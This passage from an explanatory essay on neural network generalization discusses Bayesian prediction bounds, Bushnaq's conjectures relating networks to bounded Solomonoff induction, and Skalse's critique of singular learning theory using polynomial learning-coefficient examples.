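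The inputs need not be independent or come from a single source, so the bound still holds if outdoor photographs give way to indoor ones. The price is that settings must match $w^*$ on every possible input, not just on average over the training distribution. This makes the region smaller and $C_\epsilon$ larger. (The post suggests at one point that $C_\epsilon$ would tend to be the smaller quantity, which appears to be a slip.)

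The guarantee can be weak when the distribution changes. Suppose $C_\epsilon$ is 10,000 bits and the learner sees a million outdoor photographs followed by 1,000 indoor ones. The bound allows all 10,000 bits of extra loss to fall on the indoor photographs, an average of 10 bits each, which is far worse than guessing. Solomonoff induction has the same limitation. The guarantee also requires the learner to keep updating on the new labels, whereas most networks have fixed weights once training ends.

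The derivation assumes Bayesian updating, not gradient descent, and that some setting $w^*$ predicts well. It also holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it doesn't show that networks have anything like the Solomonoff prior. To make that connection, Bushnaq conjectures that a version of Solomonoff induction with limited time and memory can predict almost as well as Bayesian learning on any given network, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. He also conjectures the reverse, that Bayesian learning on a network can predict almost as well as any program with limited time and memory, apart from a penalty for simulating a computer in the weights.

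In September 2025, Bushnaq thought that something like the first conjecture was true and that the reverse was probably false for architectures in general. The reverse might hold for recurrent networks, or for Transformers that write out intermediate steps, because these can simulate a computer. But the attempted proof for Transformers kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one, because it is hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the simulation. Without a proof of the reverse conjecture, we can't conclude that volume in weight space favours short programs.

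### Low learning coefficients and simple functions

Singular learning theory alone does not establish a preference for simple functions. Its main theorem implies that, with enough data, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on weights with a low learning coefficient among those that fit equally well. Skalse (2023) objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that nothing in the theory ties a low coefficient to a simple function. The connection depends on how the weights determine the function.

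Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 weights. The coefficient of $x^4$ is a single weight, the coefficient of $x^3$ is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for the constant term. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* claims that $x^4$ has a lower learning coefficient than the constant function 1, although 1 is simpler. Commenters questioned this ranking, and a direct calculation gives both functions the same coefficient, 5/2, when each is the true function. The volumes around them differ only by a logarithmic factor, which favours $x^4$.

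A smaller example supports the general point without this problem. In the model $f(x) = a^3 + bx^4$, if the true function is 1, the output changes roughly linearly with each weight near the solution, and the learning coefficient is 1. If the true function is $x^4$, the best value of $a$ is 0, where $a^3$ hardly changes, so the learning coefficient is $1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3$. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the region around $x^4$ is about 20 times as large as the one around 1, apart from constant factors. Writing the model as $a + bx^4$ would remove this difference without changing which functions it can express.

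Skalse calls the theory's guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it ensures good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model. The guarantee is useful only if that prior suits the problems we expect to face. Skalse still considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling to treat networks as Bayesian learners.

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, largely accepted the criticism. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalize at all, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He argued that it still makes progress by reducing that question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data. Skalse agreed that low coefficients probably go with simple functions in neural networks, but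 considered this an extra assumption. Skalse argued that if we also assume that most of a network's weight space computes simple functions, those assumptions explain generalization without singular learning theory.
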